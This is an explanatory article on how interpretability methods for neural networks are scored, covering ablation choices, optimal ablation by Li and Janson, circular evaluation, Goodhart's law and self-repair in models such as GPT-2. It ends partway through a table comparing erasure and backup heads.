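# When interpretability scores reward methods for hiding effects

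## How interpretability methods are scored when the right answer is unknown

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Its methods yield claims such as "this part of the network copies names" or "these words decided the classification". Researchers usually have no design to check these claims against, because a training procedure created the network's mechanisms by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs were good. Instead, they score the claims, most often by disturbing the part in question and measuring how much the output changes. On some of these scores, a method does best when it finds hardly any effect.

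### Components, activations and the forward pass

Most current work on the insides of networks concerns transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The computation that leads from the text to those probabilities is a forward pass. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write each layer as two additions, omitting a rescaling step:

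h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the running vector, or residual stream. Attn is the combined output of several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to a running total, so we can ask what any one part contributed. At the end, the model converts the last vector into a raw number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

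A *component* is any internal part of a model whose role someone wants to know, such as a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of many neurons). Its *activation* is the value it takes on a given input, so the same component can have different activations on different sentences.

### Mary, John and GPT-2 small

A small task called indirect object identification (IOI) recurs throughout this literature. The model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". A simple rule can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this task. Across 100,000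 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

The task suits experiments because the right answer is clear and it is easy to write a nearly identical sentence without the clue, such as one with three unrelated names. But the mechanism a model uses to solve it is not known in advance. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads, a subset of the model's components that supposedly performs the task, and reported that the circuit failed the hardest of their tests.

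### Measuring a change in the output

*Cross-entropy loss* is one of three recurring measures of output. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of 0.49 on the IOI sentences. A probability of 0.49 corresponds to a loss of about 0.71.

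*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two whole probability distributions, here the intact model's distribution P and the altered model's distribution Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

The sum runs over all tokens i, and the result is zero only if the two distributions assign every token the same probability. The formula does not use a correct answer, because the comparison is with the intact model's output.

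*Logit difference* is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer, for example "Mary" minus "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 on the IOI sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

These measures can disagree about the same experiment. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) generally recommends logit difference, because a component that raises both names' logits equally doesn't change it. Raw probability can also miss a component that suppresses the right answer, since a probability already close to zero has little room to fall. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda looked for where a larger version of GPT-2 recalls facts about a subject. The subject's last token appeared much more important when they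 measured probability (a relative weight of 4.33) than when they measured logit difference (1.22).

### Ablation and its replacement values

Researchers most often measure how much a component matters by *ablating* it. They replace its activation with another value, run the rest of the forward pass, and see how the output changes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the *ablation loss gap*, Δ, as the loss between the ablated and intact models' outputs, averaged over inputs. A large gap is supposed to mean that the component is important.

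Three choices of replacement value are common. *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero. *Mean ablation* sets it to the component's average activation over a set of inputs. *Resample ablation* sets it to the component's activation on another input, drawn at random.

A neuron's measured importance can depend heavily on the ablation method. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 10 + s, where s is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next layer subtracts 10 and outputs the result. The intact output is therefore s, and importance is measured as the average squared difference between the intact and ablated outputs. Zero ablation gives an output of −10 and a score of 101. Mean ablation gives an output of 0 and a score of 1. Resampling gives the right sign half of the time and the opposite sign otherwise, for a score of 2. All three methods remove the same information,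 the value of s, but the neuron appears about a hundred times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation.

Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation over zero ablation because, they argue, zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the model may rely on a component's average as a constant offset. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation removes what varies across the reference sentences and keeps what is constant, so the choice of sentences matters. They used sentences with three unrelated names because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is the clue the model needs.

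If the experimenter picks the other input deliberately, the procedure is usually called *activation patching*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Researchers can find the components that handle the landmark by patching in activations from "The Louvre is in", and those that track the language by patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence.

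### What a score can and cannot stand in for

Explanations of a model's behavior usually can't be checked against known right answers, the way predictions can be checked against a test set. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call checking explanations "fundamentally ill-posed" because the model's true reasoning is what the explanation was meant to uncover. They study input attribution, which assigns importance to the words of an input. Attributions are usually scored on the principle that changing an important word should change the prediction a lot. Some researchers avoid the problem by building models whose rule they know beforehand. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of this kind, uses models with a known decision tree, so explanations can be checked against a right answer, but only for models built for this purpose.

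A score can also be sound for one question and misleading for another. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with three components, A, B and C, of which only C feeds the output. Suppose C is active only if both A and B are. Inserting activations from a corrupted input into a normal run, one component at a time, identifies all three components, because each insertion breaks the behaviour. Inserting normal activations into a corrupted run restores the behaviour only at C, since repairing A leaves B broken. Now suppose that either A or B is enough to activate C. Corrupting A alone then does nothing, because B still works, while restoring A alone repairs the output. If corrupting A has no effect, that is good evidence that the model can produce the behaviour without A on that input, but poor evidence that A plays no part.

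### Three forms of circularity

Those errors come from using a sound measurement to answer the wrong question. Circularity is a different fault, in which a claim scores well for some reason other than being true. It takes three forms.

A method is *fitted to its own score* when someone optimised it for the same score used to evaluate it. Zhou and Shah searched directly for the word rankings that maximised a standard attribution score and reached 0.720, compared with 0.649 for the best established method they tried.

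A method and its score have a *shared assumption* when both use the same replacement value, probe, data or judge, so any error in it affects both. For instance, occlusion rates each word by how much the output changes when that word alone is deleted. A score that correlates ratings with those same changes must give occlusion a perfect 1.0. In "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", deleting any one adjective changes the output little, so occlusion would wrongly rate all three as unimportant and still score 1.0.

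An intervention with no effect can get the best possible score on some measures. For example, methods that erase one property from a model's activations are often scored on selectivity, meaning how little they alter everything else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) points out that an intervention that leaves the activations untouched is perfectly selective.

A method fitted to a score can still be good. Zhou and Shah argue that if a score really defines a good explanation, it makes sense to search for the explanation that maximises it. Their search-based method also did well on average on several other scores and was competitive on tests with a known answer. Those results are better evidence for the method than the 0.720 it achieved on the score it maximised, which mainly confirms that the search worked.

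Minimising the gap is not always circular. Li and Janson ask how well a model could perform, at best, without a given component, which by definition requires finding the smallest gap. For the made-up neuron, a constant replacement c gives a gap of 1 + (c − 10)², which is smallest at c = 10. Of the 101 points under zero ablation, 100 come from the choice of zero and only 1 from the missing information. The search must be restricted to replacements that don't depend on the input. Otherwise the best replacement would be the original activation, and the gap would be zero. It would still be circular to cite the small gap as evidence that this way of ablating beats the others, because searching for the smallest gap guarantees that result.

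### Double dipping and Goodhart's law

Neuroscientists ran into the problem of fitting earlier. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues described "double dipping", which means using the same data to choose what to analyse and then to analyse it. This distorts the result whenever the final statistic is not independent of the selection criterion. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 42% contained at least one such analysis, though Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of all those papers were wrong.

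Their demonstration used brain scans of people who viewed pictures while performing one of two tasks. They selected small volumes of brain tissue using all the data before dividing it into training and test halves. A classifier could apparently tell from the activity which task a person was doing, and what category of object the person saw, with more than 90% accuracy. The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they made the selection independent of the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. Accuracy for the task on the real scans also fell to chance, so that result had been an artefact. The category result was real but had been inflated, since accuracy fell to about 75% and stayed significant. They called circularity "the error that beautifies results", and noted that it makes papers more attractive to authors, reviewers and editors.

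Their main remedy, independent data, helps prevent fitting to noise but does not help with a shared assumption. Occlusion will still get its perfect correlation on new sentences, and an intervention that does nothing will be perfectly selective on any data.

Goodhart's law, which comes from Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on monetary policy, is a broader version of this worry. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting as one instance and models the general case as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the real goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. Normally distributed discrepancies do little harm, but if extreme discrepancies are common enough relative to extreme values of the goal, M and G become negatively correlated among the highest scores, and choosing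 the top scorer is actively misleading. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) argues that a score validated on one generation of methods can also lose its validity once researchers develop the next generation to raise that score.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that an explanation method's score can rise sharply without its explanations improving. The score measures how much a text classifier's confidence falls when someone deletes the words that an explanation highlights. They wrapped the classifier in a program that recognises texts with words deleted and outputs a very low confidence for them. On film reviews, one explanation method's score rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the classifier's accuracy and the explanations on ordinary text did not change. The score for randomly chosen highlights rose from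 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any method scored without the wrapper. The manipulation was deliberate, so the result does not show how often scores become misleading in this way by accident.

### The missing standard

Barez and colleagues report that interpretability lacks widely accepted evaluation standards and that different methods use incompatible measures. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, circuits and steering vectors to steer a model's output, but they judge each differently. They judge sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary, by reconstruction error and sparsity; circuits by how much of the model's behaviour they preserve; and steering vectors by how much they change it. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluation (attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability), but they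 concede that their formulas are not uniquely correct and leave open whether explanations of mechanism have an objective ground truth.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences. The model classified 56% as claiming to test faithfulness, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, a small group that may over-represent people who like these tools, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier evidence that scores for circuits depend on the researcher's choices of method as well as on the circuit.

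*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes that anyone who introduces a score fill in a standard form. One entry, "gaming risk", describes how a method could score highly without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. The paper notes that papers introducing scores rarely make this explicit.

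## Choosing the replacement value that harms the model least

Optimal ablation replaces a component's activation with one fixed value, chosen so that the model's output changes as little as possible. Li and Janson introduced it in 2024 and argue that it measures a component's importance better than zero, mean or resample ablation. Because the value is chosen to minimize the change, a low result is partly built into the method, so the argument for using it has to explain what that minimum tells us about the component.

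### The best performance without a component

Li and Janson begin by asking how well the model could have done on a given task without this component. Each part of that question determines part of their method.

"How well" means how closely the predictions match the intact model's, measured by KL divergence, not how many answers are correct. A component that makes the model worse at the task can therefore still count as important, because removing it changes the predictions. Li and Janson prefer this measure partly because a search for high accuracy could leave out mechanisms that hurt the model's performance on the task but still affect its behavior.

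"The model could have done" means that the experimenter may change the component's value and nothing else. All the weights stay as they were.

"Without this component" means that the replacement value must be statistically independent of the input. Li and Janson call any such replacement *total ablation*, which includes zero, mean and resample ablation. They class adding random noise to an activation as *partial ablation*, because the noisy value still depends on the original one.

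The question is also about the best performance. Suppose two procedures both remove all the information the component carried about the input, but one harms the model more. The missing information cannot explain the difference, because both procedures remove it. Li and Janson conclude that the procedure with the smaller loss better measures what the component contributed.

### Deletion and spoofing

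The argument for choosing the least harmful replacement value rests on a distinction between two kinds of harm. The *deletion effect* is the harm from later layers losing the information that the component carried about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm from the replacement value giving later layers false or contradictory information.

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Normally it gives the right label a probability of 1. If it lost the component's information and handled the loss sensibly, it would give each label a probability of one half, and the KL divergence from its normal output would be ln 2, or about 0.69. But if the experimenter inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite. Spoofing can therefore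 occur even when the inserted activation is one the classifier normally produces.

Spoofing can also happen when the replacement value indicates one input while the rest of the model reflects another. Later layers then receive a combination that never occurred in training and may respond erratically.

One way to prevent spoofing is to train the model from the start with dropout, which sets randomly chosen components to zero. Later layers then learn to treat zero as "no information", so zero ablation accurately measures the effect of deleting a component. Li and Janson reject this as a general solution because it produces a different model from the one under study. Dropout also tends to spread each computation over many components, which makes the model harder to analyze.

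### The constant and the proof

Write M(x) for the model's normal output on input x, and M_A(x, a) for its output when component A has the value a. For any constant a, the average loss is

g(a) = E_x [ L( M_A(x, a), M(x) ) ]

where L is the loss between the two outputs and E_x is the average over the task's inputs. The optimal constant a* is the value of a that makes g(a) smallest:

a* = arg min_a g(a)

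The ablation loss gap under optimal ablation, Δ_opt, is g(a*).

The proof that no total ablation can have a smaller gap takes three steps. Let R be the replacement used by some other method. It may be a fixed number, as in zero and mean ablation, or random, as in resample ablation. Because R is independent of the input, the average loss on those occasions when R happens to equal a is exactly g(a). The method's overall gap is therefore the average of g(R) over the possible values of R. Every one of those values is at least g(a*), so their average is too:

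Δ = E_R [ g(R) ] ≥ g(a*) = Δ_opt

The first step fails if R depends on the input, so noise and deliberately chosen activations can produce a smaller gap than the optimal constant.

Optimal ablation generalises mean ablation. If the output depends on the component through a fixed linear rule and the loss is squared error, the best constant is the component's mean. Transformers are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor choice for them.

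No formula gives a* for a real model, so Li and Janson start at the mean and use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the constant in the direction that lowers the loss. The search can stop short of the true minimum, so apart from sampling error, the gaps they publish are upper bounds on the real Δ_opt.

For single components, the method fits a separate constant at each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one shared constant for all later positions. Only the longest prompts reach the last positions, so a separate value there would partly identify the prompt and give the model information that the replacement is meant to remove.

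### Results for single components

Li and Janson compared the methods on the IOI task, in which GPT-2 small must name the person who receives something. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in turn.

They also included *counterfactual ablation*, a form of activation patching that replaces a component's activation with its activation on a "neutral" version of the same input. For IOI, the neutral version is the same sentence with random other names. Most of the words stay the same, which limits the conflict between the replacement and the rest of the model. The replacement depends on the input, so this is a partial ablation, which the proof does not cover. A variant, counterfactual mean ablation, uses the average activation over the neutral sentences.

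| Method | Average Δ | Median ratio of Δ_opt to this method's Δ | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The proof shows that the ratios for zero, mean and resample ablation cannot exceed 100%, but how far below 100% they fall is an empirical result. For the median component, a better constant removes about nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation and about two thirds of the loss under mean ablation.

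The averages fall even more than the medians. The average optimal gap is 6% of the average zero-ablation gap and 9% of the average mean-ablation gap, which suggests the biggest reductions are among the components that rank as most important under ordinary ablation. The choice of replacement therefore matters most for the components researchers are most likely to write about.

### Two small models with known answers

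Two made-up models show when the minimum is a sensible measure and when it misleads. In both, the loss is the squared difference between the intact and ablated outputs.

In the first model, the output is A, which is 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half. As with the neuron whose activation was 10 + s, zero ablation gives the largest gap. Its Δ is (16 + 36)/2 = 26, compared with 1 for mean ablation and 2 for resampling. No constant gives a smaller gap than the mean, 5, so Δ_opt is also 1.

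For this model, any replacement R that is independent of the input gives

Δ = Var(A) + Var(R) + (mean of A − mean of R)²

where Var is the variance. The first term, which equals 1, is the deletion effect, and no choice of R can reduce it. The other two are spoofing. Zero ablation adds 25 because zero is far from A's average, and resampling adds 1 because the replacement varies in a way that has nothing to do with the input. If A had been −1 or 1 instead of 4 or 6, zero ablation would have given a Δ of 1. It would thus rate two components as differing 26-fold in importance when they carry the same signal and differ only by a constant. Optimal ablation rates them equally.

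The second model outputs max(A, B), the larger of two components. Both A and B equal x, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the intact output is x. Setting A to zero doesn't change the output, because B still equals x, so zero ablation and optimal ablation both give a Δ of 0. Mean ablation sets A to 0.5, which raises the output from 0 to 0.5 when x is 0 and changes nothing when x is 1, for a Δ of 0.125. Resampling A changes the output from 0 to 1 a quarter of the time, for a Δ of 0.25.

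By symmetry, B also gets an optimal score of 0. But ablating both components together removes all of the model's information about x. The best it can then do is output 0.5 every time, so Δ_opt is 0.25.

Mean and resample ablation don't detect A's role here. All of their loss comes from spoofing, on inputs where x is 0 and the replacement pushes the output too high. Zero ablation agrees with optimal ablation only by luck. If the output were the smaller of A and B, zero ablation would give a loss of 0.5, while an optimal constant of 1 would still give a loss of 0.

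| Made-up model, ablating A alone | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is A (4 or 6) | 26 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Output is max(A, B) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output is min(A, B) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |

Li and Janson take a Δ_opt near zero to confirm that a component provides no relevant information for the task. In the max model, that is true only if "relevant" means "not available anywhere else". A is a working part of the model, and forcing it to 1 when x is 0 changes the output.

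Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each is sufficient. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, either of two components can activate a third, so any method that ablates one component at a time will miss both. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) recommends testing sets of components, and also inserting high activations where a component is normally inactive. In the max model, the second test would reveal A.

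It is uncertain how often real models behave like the max model. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated exact, simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He notes that when several components push towards the same output, their effects often add up, so each has some measurable effect of its own. Partial overdetermination seems more likely. For example, if a later component is already close to its maximum response, removing either of its two inputs alone will barely lower that response, so both inputs will look unimportant.

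### Is all of the excess loss spoofing?

Optimal ablation seems to have no published critique. The objections here follow from its definition and from limits that Li and Janson state.

Li and Janson say that the excess, Δ − Δ_opt, is "entirely caused by spoofing" for any total ablation. They reason that the optimal constant gives later layers no more information than the other replacements do, yet causes less harm. This is a sound way to divide up the loss, provided that "deletion" means the loss that no constant can avoid. But it also suggests that the optimal constant merely avoids doing damage, when it could instead switch the model to a different way of computing the answer.

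In a third made-up model, A and B again both equal x, which is 0 or 1. The output is A if A is at least zero, and B otherwise. On real inputs A is never negative, so B never affects the output. Replacing A with −1 makes the model switch to B, so every output is correct and Δ_opt is 0. If the replacement had to be between 0 and 1, the best constant would be 0.5 and the gap would be 0.25, the same as under mean ablation. Under Li and Janson's definition, all of that 0.25 is spoofing and the deletion effect is zero, even though A alone produced every output of the intact model.

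Li and Janson acknowledge among their limitations that the method may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model that kept spare mechanisms would be wasting capacity. However, Mueller cites evidence that redundancy is very common in trained networks, and that researchers can remove many of a network's parts without much loss of performance. Redundant parts that work side by side still differ from a dormant part that a constant can switch on, and neither paper measures how often such dormant parts occur.

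Li and Janson tested a more extreme worry, that fitting constants amounts to retraining the model. They kept a random selection of the model's connections and replaced the rest with fitted constants. On IOI the loss was 2.72, compared with 0.18 for a circuit chosen by their search method. So the constants cannot make arbitrary parts of GPT-2 small do the task. The result doesn't show whether they sometimes activate a part that can do the task but that the intact model doesn't use.

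### Constants outside the natural range

In the model with the switch, the problem arose when the search left A's natural range, the set of activations that occur on ordinary inputs. The definition of a* allows this. Li and Janson fit each attention head's constant in the space of outputs that the head can produce, so the constant cannot affect directions that the head could never write to. But that space is much larger than the set of outputs the head produces on ordinary inputs.

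Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, studied the general problem, though not optimal ablation itself. They found that three common ways of altering a model's activations all produced activations measurably different from natural ones. The difference is harmless for claims about the model's overall behaviour if it lies in directions that later layers ignore. But if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, the experiment may reveal little about how the model normally works.

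Grant and colleagues illustrate a hidden pathway with a network of three hidden units that assigns an input to class A when its score is positive. Natural class A inputs score 0.25 or 0.5, and class B inputs score 0. The researchers add the average difference between the two classes to the class B activations, which raises the scores to 0.5 and 0.25. This seems to show what makes an input class A, but the score of 0.5 comes entirely from a hidden unit that no natural input of either class activates. When they move the altered activations to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, that unit stops activating and the switch to class A disappears.

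Older methods have the same problem to some degree. Mueller mentions a pair of neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre, a point that no input produces. Li and Janson argue that almost any change to a single component takes the model outside its natural range, because components largely determine one another. One can usually work out a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing it alone creates a combination that never occurs.

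That is a fair reply to a demand that every ablation look natural, but optimal ablation is especially likely to activate a hidden pathway. Zero, mean and resample ablation might do so by accident, while a search for the lowest loss will tend to find such a pathway whenever it helps. A simple check would be to run the search twice, once freely and once restricted to mixtures of natural activations. In the model with the switch, the free search would give 0 and the restricted search 0.25, and the difference would reveal the problem.

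### What the constant keeps from the task

The optimal constant also depends on the set of inputs, and it can preserve anything those inputs have in common. If a component has the value 10 on every input in the task, the best constant is 10 and Δ_opt is zero, even if the model would perform far worse without that value.

This is a practical concern on IOI. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names to avoid it, but Li and Janson fitted their constants to the IOI sentences themselves. A constant could therefore preserve the signal that a name has occurred twice, and a component that carries this signal would look unimportant.

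*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, argues that zero and mean ablation measure different kinds of importance, because zero ablation removes both a head's average output and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Optimal ablation removes the variation and replaces the average with whichever value harms the model least. The study used zero ablation, interpreted a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output, and left optimal ablation to future work.

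Removing a component can mean removing its whole output or only the variation in that output across inputs. Someone who plans to delete a head to save memory, and will put nothing in its place, needs to know the effect of removing the whole output, while someone who wants to know where the model distinguishes one input from another needs to know the effect of removing the variation. Optimal ablation addresses only the latter, and does so more consistently than resample or zero ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes resample, zero and mean ablation as doses whose size depends on the data and not on the experimenter.

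### Agreement with counterfactual ablation

Li and Janson compare Δ_opt with counterfactual ablation, which they regard as probably the best earlier measure of deletion. The result of this comparison does not follow from the definition of Δ_opt. Optimal ablation ranks the 156 components in nearly the same order as counterfactual ablation, with a correlation of 0.907. The next best method reaches 0.833.

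This is real evidence, because Li and Janson did not fit the constants to counterfactual results and nothing in the proof implies that the rankings should match. A total ablation can also rank the components quite differently, as zero ablation does with its correlation of 0.590.

But the two methods are only partly independent. Both use the same model and sentences, measure change in the same way, and ablate one component at a time, so they can make the same mistakes. For example, if the neutral input in the max model leaves A at 0, counterfactual ablation also gives A a score of zero, and the two methods agree even though both have missed A.

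Optimal and counterfactual ablation also agree more on how components rank than on the size of their gaps. For the median component, the optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap (0.0296 against 0.0035). Some components must therefore have counterfactual gaps far larger than their optimal ones. Li and Janson attribute such differences to spoofing that remains in counterfactual ablation. They argue that the neutral input removes no more information than a constant does, so a larger loss must come from something else. They may be right, but then counterfactual ablation supports only the ranking and can't confirm how large the gaps should be.

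Regardless of this comparison, optimal ablation has a practical advantage because its fitted constant does not require a matching sentence. Counterfactual ablation works well only if the two inputs match word for word in most positions. To study the effect of "not", one might compare "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it by one place, so patching activations from the second sentence into the first would put the activation for "city" where the first sentence has "in".

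Li and Janson provide another kind of evidence with a tool that reads predictions from the middle of a model. The tool takes the last token's running vector at a chosen layer and passes it through the rest of the model, but replaces the output of every later attention layer at that position with a fitted constant, so no further information can arrive from earlier words. They compared it with the tuned lens, an existing tool that uses a linear map to translate the middle vector into a final one. Both tools are trained to match the model's final prediction, so the new tool's lower loss mainly confirms that its training worked.

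Their next test was less circular. They disturbed the middle vector and checked whether each tool's prediction changed as the model's did, in both size and direction. Neither tool had been trained for this, and the one with fitted constants did better at every layer. That tool has a built-in advantage because it runs the vector through the model's own MLPs, so it shares much of the machinery it has to imitate. They also used both tools on 15 text classification datasets, where answers read from a middle layer are sometimes more accurate than the model's final answers. The gain was larger for the tool with fitted constants on 12 of the 15 datasets when the prompt contained correct examples, and on 11 when it contained incorrect ones. These results show that fitted constants can keep a model working sensibly with many attention layers ablated, but not that Δ_opt ranks the importance of single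 components correctly.

### What a minimum can establish

The best defence of optimal ablation is that the minimum is the correct answer to Li and Janson's question, so it cannot be an understatement. Any larger number would be wrong, even if it made the component look more important.

A similar approach in statistics measures a variable's importance by how much worse the best possible predictor becomes without it. If another variable is an exact copy, the importance is zero, which is correct as a statement about prediction. Li and Janson point out the connection, but they measure importance to one fixed model, not to every predictor that someone could build.

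Under this definition, a large Δ_opt is strong evidence that a component matters, because it means that no constant can replace the component while the rest of the model stays the same. A small Δ_opt is much weaker evidence that a component doesn't matter, because it shows only that at least one constant does little harm. That constant might work because another component carries the same information, because the task's inputs are all alike in the relevant respect, or because the model has switched to a route it doesn't normally use.

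To show that a part is dispensable, we should check that the harm stays small for every replacement, including the worst. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes this approach when training a method for splitting up a model's weights, by searching for the ablations that increase the loss the most.

Δ_opt measures only distance from the intact model's predictions, so it does not show whether a component helps or hinders the correct answer. It also does not separate a component's normal contribution from self-repair, in which later components offset part of an ablation. Li and Janson doubt that anyone can prove that one summary of a component's causal effects is the right one, so they justify their measure partly by how useful it is in practice.

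Few other researchers seem to have tested how useful optimal ablation is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists it among the available methods, but its experiments use zero ablation, with mean ablation as a check.

### When a low loss makes a component look important

Minimising the loss can also make components look more important. It does so in another of Li and Janson's experiments, because a component's score there rises as the loss falls.

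The experiment concerns factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the model should answer "Paris". An earlier method called causal tracing looks for the components that retrieve the fact. It first corrupts the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", by adding strong random noise to the vectors that represent its tokens, which makes the right answer less likely. It then restores one component's original activation and measures how much of the lost probability comes back. The score is the average indirect effect (AIE):

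AIE = max( 0, 1 − E[ max(0, p − p_restored) ] / ( E[p] − E[p_corrupted] ) )

Here p is the intact model's probability for the right answer, p_corrupted is that probability after corruption, and p_restored is that probability after corruption and restoration. An AIE of 100% means that restoring the component recovers all the probability lost to corruption, and 0% means that it recovers none.

Instead of using noise, Li and Janson replaced every subject token with a constant. For each component they studied, they chose the constant that minimised the numerator of the fraction, which is the shortfall that remains after restoration. A smaller shortfall means a higher AIE for the same loss of probability. So fitting the constant tends to raise a component's importance here, even though it lowers importance in ordinary ablation.

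The constants were fitted on 60% of the facts and tested on the remaining 40%. The intact model gave the right answers an average probability of 30.6%, which fell to 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the fitted constants. Restoring attention outputs at the last token, five neighbouring layers at a time, produced a peak AIE of 42.6% with the constants, at layers 30 to 34, and 20.2% with noise. At these peaks, the probability recovered by about 9 percentage points with the constants and fewer than 4 with noise, so the different starting points don't fully explain the gap.

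Li and Janson interpret the higher peak as locating factual recall more precisely. Noise may cause spoofing, because the restored component carries information about the Eiffel Tower while the corrupted tokens carry garbled information. A well-chosen constant would reduce that conflict. But each component is judged using the constant that suits it best, which could create favourable conditions that the component never has in normal use.

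Fitting the constants lowered some effects, so it did not simply inflate everything. For windows centred on attention layers 15 to 23, the average AIE fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with fitted constants. Effects also fell for the MLPs at the subject's last token, which earlier work had identified as important for recall. Restoring these MLPs in windows of five layers gave an AIE of 19.3% with noise and 11.1% with constants. Restoring the MLPs at all of the subject's tokens gave similar AIEs, 33.8% with noise and 35.2% with constants. Li and Janson take this as some evidence that the subject's earlier tokens matter more than researchers had thought.

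However, the comparison changes two things at once. Unlike the noise, the constant is fitted, and it also removes all information about the subject, while the noise leaves some. The leftover information could explain why noise gives many components a small positive effect. Replacing the subject's tokens with their average vector would separate the two explanations, because it would remove the information without any fitting. There is also no known right answer for where GPT-2 XL retrieves its facts. Li and Janson say it remains to be seen whether locating recall in this way helps with practical tasks such as editing what a model knows.

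## Compensation inside the model, and ablations chosen to do the most harm

A well-chosen replacement value can reduce spoofing, but the ablation still changes the inputs to later components. Their outputs then change too, which sometimes offsets part of what the ablation removed. Researchers call this *self-repair*, and it can make the effect of ablating a component much smaller than the component's own contribution to the output.

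### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found an early case of compensation on the IOI task. Three attention heads in GPT-2 small, the *name movers*, copy the right name to the output. Ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads' outputs changed. Several heads that had contributed little, the *backup name movers*, became main contributors to the right answer. Two *negative name movers*, which normally lower the right name's logit, lowered it less.

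Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible, since it trains a model to work with components missing. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues still found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

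McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. When they ablated middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from another attention layer contributing more, which they named the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally reduce the preferred token's logit (a behavior they call *erasure*) and reduced it less after the ablation.

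Erasure and backup can produce the same measurements. Suppose component P adds 10 to a logit. In a model with erasure, a later component N subtracts 70% of whatever P adds. In a model with backup, a later component B adds 7, but only when P is missing.

| | Intact logit | P ablated | N or B ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure (N) | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
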